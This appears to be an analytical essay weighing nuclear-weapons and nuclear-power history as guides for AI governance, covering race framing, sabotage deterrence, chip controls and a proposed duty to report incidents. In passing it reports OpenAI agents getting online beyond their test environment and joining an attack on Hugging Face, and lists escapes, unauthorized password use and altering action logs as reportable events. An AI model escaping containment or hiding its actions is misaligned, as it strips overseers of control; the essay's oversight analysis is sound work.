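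So Kennedy's forecast was a heeded warning in some countries and a false alarm in others. The treaty may deserve a little more credit than the essay gives it, because it made pressure on countries like South Korea easier to justify and because Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty came into force in 1970. But the list is convincing on the main point, that the agreements worked best on governments that had other reasons to stop.

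The essay casts just as much doubt on the long peace. It describes Washington and Moscow in October 1962 as one or two decisions away from nuclear war. Besides the Soviet submarine, it mentions an American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Digi24's headline gave the central point of the argument, that luck can run out. Similarly, Kluth thinks Oppenheimer's image of the two superpowers as scorpions in a bottle may be too optimistic for AI, because the superpowers at least had time to settle into a stable stand-off.

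Luck and good management can both have played a part, though. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and it gave them a better chance of handling the next crisis. With only one history to study, nobody can say how much each contributed to the 81 years without a nuclear attack. It is fair to conclude that nuclear control partly worked, with help from luck, and that people who cite it as proof that AI is manageable are claiming too much. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) also argues that the comparison inflates expectations.

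The value of a partial success depends on how dangerous each failure is. Four countries got the bomb despite efforts to stop them, and the world has so far lived with that because governments with nuclear weapons have strong reasons not to use them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one superhuman system could kill everyone, four such failures with AI would mean four chances for that to happen.

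## Are the stories too vague to guide policy?

The history of nuclear weapons has led people to opposite conclusions about AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A few months later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligent AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A government therefore needs more than this history to decide whether to pursue such a program.

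### Five policies from one history

The commission's proposal relies on the success of the original project, which gave the United States a bomb four years before any other country. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a presidential order that November compared the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

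Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an AI equivalent of Cold War deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains it, each side could attack the computing infrastructure that the other's most advanced AI depends on, and the threat might deter both from trying to dominate alone.

Other proposals borrow from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an expert body with wide powers of inspection, like the IAEA. Minval, which translated the September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has suggested a treaty that would let only countries with good enough domestic regulation hold powerful chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, have revived the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control.

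| Policy for AI | Feature of nuclear history it relies on | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| State crash programme | A well-funded government project built the bomb first | There is a finish line, and crossing it first gives a lasting lead |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Each superpower could destroy the other, so neither attacked | Rivals can detect a dangerous project and disable it in time |
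| Inspection agency | IAEA inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium | Dangerous work leaves something that inspectors can count |
| Controls on chips | A bomb needs material that very few countries can make | Dangerous systems will go on needing scarce chips |
| International monopoly | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for one authority to do all the dangerous work | Governments will hand their leading projects to a body they do not control |

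Some of these policies are compatible; for example, an inspection agency could count chips. But threats of sabotage are meant to prevent a crash programme to win the race, and no government could run such a programme while handing the same work to an international body.

Several of the policies also fit the history badly. Cold War deterrence discouraged each side from using the bombs it had, but did not stop either from building more. Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for sabotaging AI projects, and their record is mixed. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's programme. A large data centre may be easier to find and disable than a buried enrichment plant, but the evidence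 for that has to come from engineers and intelligence agencies.

The crash programme has a similar problem. The Manhattan Project had a definite goal, a device that would explode, whereas a country that "acquired" advanced AI might have to keep spending to stay ahead. The project was also secret, while the commission proposed its race publicly, so the rival could hear about it and respond. No government ever carried out the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for a monopoly, so we know that serious people once proposed one but not how well it would have worked.

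### Where the technologies differ

Critics of these proposals mostly argue that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Horowitz and Kahn think that basing AI policy on the comparison at all is conceptually flawed. The differences they and others name are real, but each weakens the case for some of the proposals much more than for others.

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. But people can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model, as Digi24 notes in its account of the Foreign Affairs essay. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). When they wrote, many models only a generation behind the best were free to download.

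This objection is strong against any plan to contain finished models, but much weaker against controls on chips. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that advanced AI needs physical inputs, as a bomb does, and that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for advanced AI. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues also admit that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, and that controlling chips comes too late once someone has released a model trained on them.

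Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb. In 2023, by Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. But this difference is partly a result of policy. The American company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant under contract, and in 1946 Congress decided that the government would own all such material. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments should take control of AI too. Klyman and Piliero also list AI's lack of heavy regulation as a difference, but that is hardly a reason not to regulate it. Their stronger point is that governments today have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge, so taking control would be harder than it was in 1946.

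AI's general usefulness makes it hard to write a rule that bans dangerous uses and permits the rest. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has cooperation agreements with nearly 50 countries that depend on this distinction. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, because a system that helps chemists discover drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They make the nuclear line sound sharper than it is, since the same enrichment plants can serve power stations and bombs, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report recognised. Still, inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, but they can't learn what an AI model's users intend by measuring the model.

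The Foreign Affairs essay and Klyman and Piliero both stress that AI has had no Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. If they are right, every ambitious policy will be hard to adopt, whatever precedent inspired it. That is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't help anyone choose between inspectors and chip controls. The argument also conflicts a little with the critics' other advice, a voluntary promise between rivals, because that needs agreement about the danger too.

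Gibbons is more selective, and finds the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She notes that the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when people misuse what the company has released. She identifies the problem well, but the United States has not solved it. Members of Congress have proposed bills to stop a president from launching first without anyone else's consent, and most Americans dislike the present arrangement, yet the president still has sole authority. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree, and they would be a better model for an AI company's board.

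Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, made a broader argument in 2024 against most analogies for AI risk. He said that people choose them selectively and rarely show that they hold, and that an optimist could find equally apt analogies that are reassuring. He would rather people reason directly from what they know about how AI systems work and how developers train them. This is good advice where such knowledge exists, but it helps much less in predicting whether China and the United States would keep an agreement, because the main evidence on that is how governments have behaved before.

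A rule can transfer between two very different technologies if the particular problem it solves is the same in both. Aeroplanes were unlike any earlier technology, but governments licensed pilots much as they had long licensed ships' officers. The Foreign Affairs essay concludes that the system for governing AI will have to be unique because AI resembles no earlier technology, but this conclusion does not follow.

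Klyman and Piliero themselves draw on other precedents, including the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet warships warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. They also recommend a joint American and Chinese promise to limit AI in influence operations, modelled on a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials were accusing China of breaking that pledge within about three years. A promise about software is hard to check, and choosing an analogy other than the bomb does not make it easier.

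### What a comparison can offer

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that they matter less than the critics think. In the 43 works she reviews, scholars often use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. The history can supply concepts, show what will not work, and widen the range of options people are willing to discuss.

The concepts are often helpful. Kluth's use of Chicken is a simple example. Hatz describes a more technical one, a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race between companies for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Suppose, to use invented figures, that safety research cuts the chance of disaster from each new system a company deploys from 4% to 3%, but the company then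 deploys two systems a year instead of one. The yearly risk rises from 4% to 1 − 0.97<sup>2</sup>, or about 5.9%.

A regulator who knows this will think to ask how companies respond to safer technology. But whether to fund safety research depends on how strongly they respond, which can't be worked out from any Cold War concept. If the company in the example still deployed only one system a year, the research would cut the risk by a quarter. Concepts therefore help people analyse a policy, but they aren't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

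The stories offer even less guidance when they only widen the range of options. Zaidi and Dafoe think the proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical international control today, because people as serious as Niels Bohr once supported something similar. That may help public debate. But nuclear history has also made the commission's crash programme, another radical option, respectable, and a longer list of options is harder to choose from without a way to rank them.

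The stories come closest to guiding policy when they show what will not work, because they can then rule out an option. Ord's history of Soviet spying is a reason not to rely on secrecy to protect a long lead, and Boudreaux's account of the Baruch Plan is a reason not to offer a rival terms that would keep it permanently behind. These lessons hold only if the supposed cause of each failure was the real one, which remains doubtful for the Baruch Plan. Even then, a government that has ruled out one-sided agreements still has to decide what a fair one would contain.

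Hatz includes in this category findings that a nuclear success would not transfer to AI. For example, many scholars doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could work, because software changes fast and is hard to monitor. This is useful to know, but it comes from examining AI, and someone who had never heard of the IAEA could conclude the same by asking what an inspector would look at.

Her review also cannot show how often nuclear comparisons improve policy. She included only works that discussed a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so the review would leave out scholars who thought the comparison yielded no recommendations. She did not compare the 43 works with studies that addressed the same problems without an analogy. She observes that the favoured precedents have shifted from those of the 1940s to later treaties and regulators, and suggests that the most relevant one may change faster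 than researchers can study it.

Hatz finds the most optimism among scholars of domestic safety regulation, who usually cite nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, as the precedent. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Lessons for domestic regulators can also be more precise, because regulators can give orders.

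### Testing "do not race"

A usable lesson specifies who must act, when, what they must do, how others can measure compliance, and what evidence would show the lesson to be wrong. If no evidence could count against it, its supporters can explain away any result. The most common lesson drawn from the atomic bomb and from 1914, "do not race", meets none of these requirements.

The lesson that companies should not move too fast does not define "too fast." A company that trains a new model every three months may be moving faster than it thinks is safe, or it may sincerely believe that three months is long enough, and an inspector could not tell which from its schedule. The lesson also does not settle who should slow down first, which is the question rivals disagree on.

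People who accept that an AI race exists often conclude that their side should move faster. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes how American politicians and lobbyists cite a race with China as a reason for light regulation, and quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that technology companies have used the same story to argue for export controls and military partnerships. An article in Common Dreams uses the Manhattan Project to argue that trying to outpace rivals brings no safety. People on both sides could agree on every fact about the 1940s and still disagree about whether to race.

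*Are you really in a race?* offers a more practical version. It draws on Szilard and on Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its first recommendation is to make sure the race is real. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few and that the United States was ahead.

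That advice can pass the test with some additions. Before funding a crash programme, Congress could require the intelligence agencies to report within 90 days on whether China has a comparable one, and could end the funding if later reports showed that it did not. Anyone could check whether the agencies had delivered the report. The rule would be a poor one if their estimates were no better than guesses, as they were for much of the missile scare. But history supplies only a reason for wanting such a rule, not the 90-day deadline or the power to end the funding.

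How well a prohibition works also depends on how well compliance can be checked. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests, in which the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a year each would allow to determine whether a tremor had been an earthquake or an underground explosion. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from far away, but allowed tests underground. The proposed ban was clear, but the two countries adopted it only where they could detect violations.

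### A duty to report serious incidents

Nuclear power offers a more precise lesson: operators should have to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. An American nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four hours of most automatic shutdowns of a running reactor. It must also send a written report on many kinds of event within 60 days. Many of the triggers are physical events, such as the emergency cooling system pumping water into the reactor, so staff do not first have to decide whether the event was serious.

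| | "Do not race" | Duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Everyone, or whoever is ahead | Any company that trains or runs frontier AI |
| When | Before it is too late | Within 24 hours of noticing, with a full account in 60 days |
| What they must do | Go no faster than is safe | Report any event on a published list |
| How to measure compliance | No agreed way | Auditors search a random sample of the company's logs for events that it did not report |
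| What would show it wrong | Unclear | Other companies keep suffering failures that someone has already reported |

The time limits and the audit are invented examples, and a legislature could choose others. The list of events matters most. Hatz cites Ortega's recommendation that AI developers decide in advance which kinds of event are reportable. For AI agents, the list might include reaching a network outside the test environment, using a password nobody gave them, and altering the records of their own actions.

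A badly drawn list of reportable incidents could miss the cases that matter. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as signed, counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Regulators who want early warning of disasters need reports of events that did no harm, not only of those that killed or injured someone.

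The events of summer 2026 suggest what a better list could achieve. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours that its agents had got online in May, a regulator could have known roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the regulator might not have acted on the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, and the operators at Three Mile Island still got no warning. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty on the regulator to read the reports and pass on what other companies need to know.

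Counting reports is a poor way to judge success. Suppose companies have 200 incidents one year and report 30% of them, then have 150 the next year and report 60%. Reports rise from 60 to 90 even though incidents fall by a quarter. An audit can correct for this. If auditors independently find 20 incidents in a sample of a company's logs, and the company had reported 15 of them, it is probably reporting about three-quarters of its incidents. That estimate will be too high if the incidents the company hides are also the hardest for auditors to find.

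This lesson transfers better than the others because reporting could work the same way in both industries. A report helps when several operators share a weakness that only one has discovered. If every major AI lab has the problem behind the attack, as OpenAI suggests, a report from one should help the rest. An important difference is that AI changes faster. A power station may run for decades, so a lesson about its valves stays useful, but an AI company may have replaced its model before the 60-day account arrives. The account would then be more useful for its description of the containment and monitoring, which change less often than models do.

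### Why AI has no core-damage frequency

American reactor regulation also has a number for how safe is safe enough, something people who write about AI often wish for. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, with a similar goal for cancer. An average American's yearly risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000, so the limit for a reactor came to about five in ten million.

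Deaths among neighbours are hard to predict, so regulators also use a simpler figure, the core-damage frequency. This is how often a reactor's fuel would overheat badly enough to be seriously damaged. The goal is at most once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor, which would allow about one damaged core per century across the roughly 100 reactors in the United States.

To estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause the damage and multiply the probabilities along each one. In an invented example, a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one such emergency out of 1,000, and the staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of five. This sequence would damage the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Engineers do the same for the other sequences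 and add the results. They use decades of records to estimate how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

As a rough check, five large power reactors worldwide have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, all disabled by the same tsunami. That rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years is worse than the American goal, although it includes designs that the United States never licensed. A figure based on five reactors is imprecise, but it is enough to cast serious doubt on an operator's claim of one in a million.

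AI lacks nearly everything that makes this calculation possible. Engineers can define core damage by temperature, while observers of the attack on Hugging Face still disagree about whether OpenAI lost control. AI also has no agreed unit like the reactor-year. Even if a model failed seriously in only one task out of 100 million, copies carrying out a billion tasks a day would produce ten serious failures a day. No one has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a disaster, or failure rates for the steps in each. Even with those rates, multiplying them would be misleading if agents searched for weaknesses, as OpenAI's did.

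Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. The arithmetic is the same as for years without a nuclear war. A system with a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial has about a 5% chance of getting through 3/*p* trials without a failure, so 30,000 trials without one are good evidence that *p* is below one in 10,000. Reactor engineers can't wait 30,000 years for such evidence, but an AI company might run 30,000 short tests in a day. The result applies only to tasks like those in the test and to a model that behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The company also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

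Hatz reports that Wasil and colleagues want developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. This is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But for the risk of losing control of a highly capable system, a company could meet a limit of one in 10,000 by making optimistic assumptions, and the regulator would have no record of past failures to contradict it with.

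American nuclear power stations had been running for almost 30 years before the government set numerical safety goals in 1986. For most of that time, it relied on design rules, such as requiring several barriers around the fuel and more than one way to cool it. Even now, regulators use the core-damage figure as a benchmark for judging plants and changes to them, but don't require each plant to prove that it meets the figure. An AI regulator could similarly begin with rules about containment and with quantities that outsiders can already measure, such as how long a company takes to notice an escape staged by an auditor. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator could limit such delays long before anyone can calculate the yearly chance of losing control.
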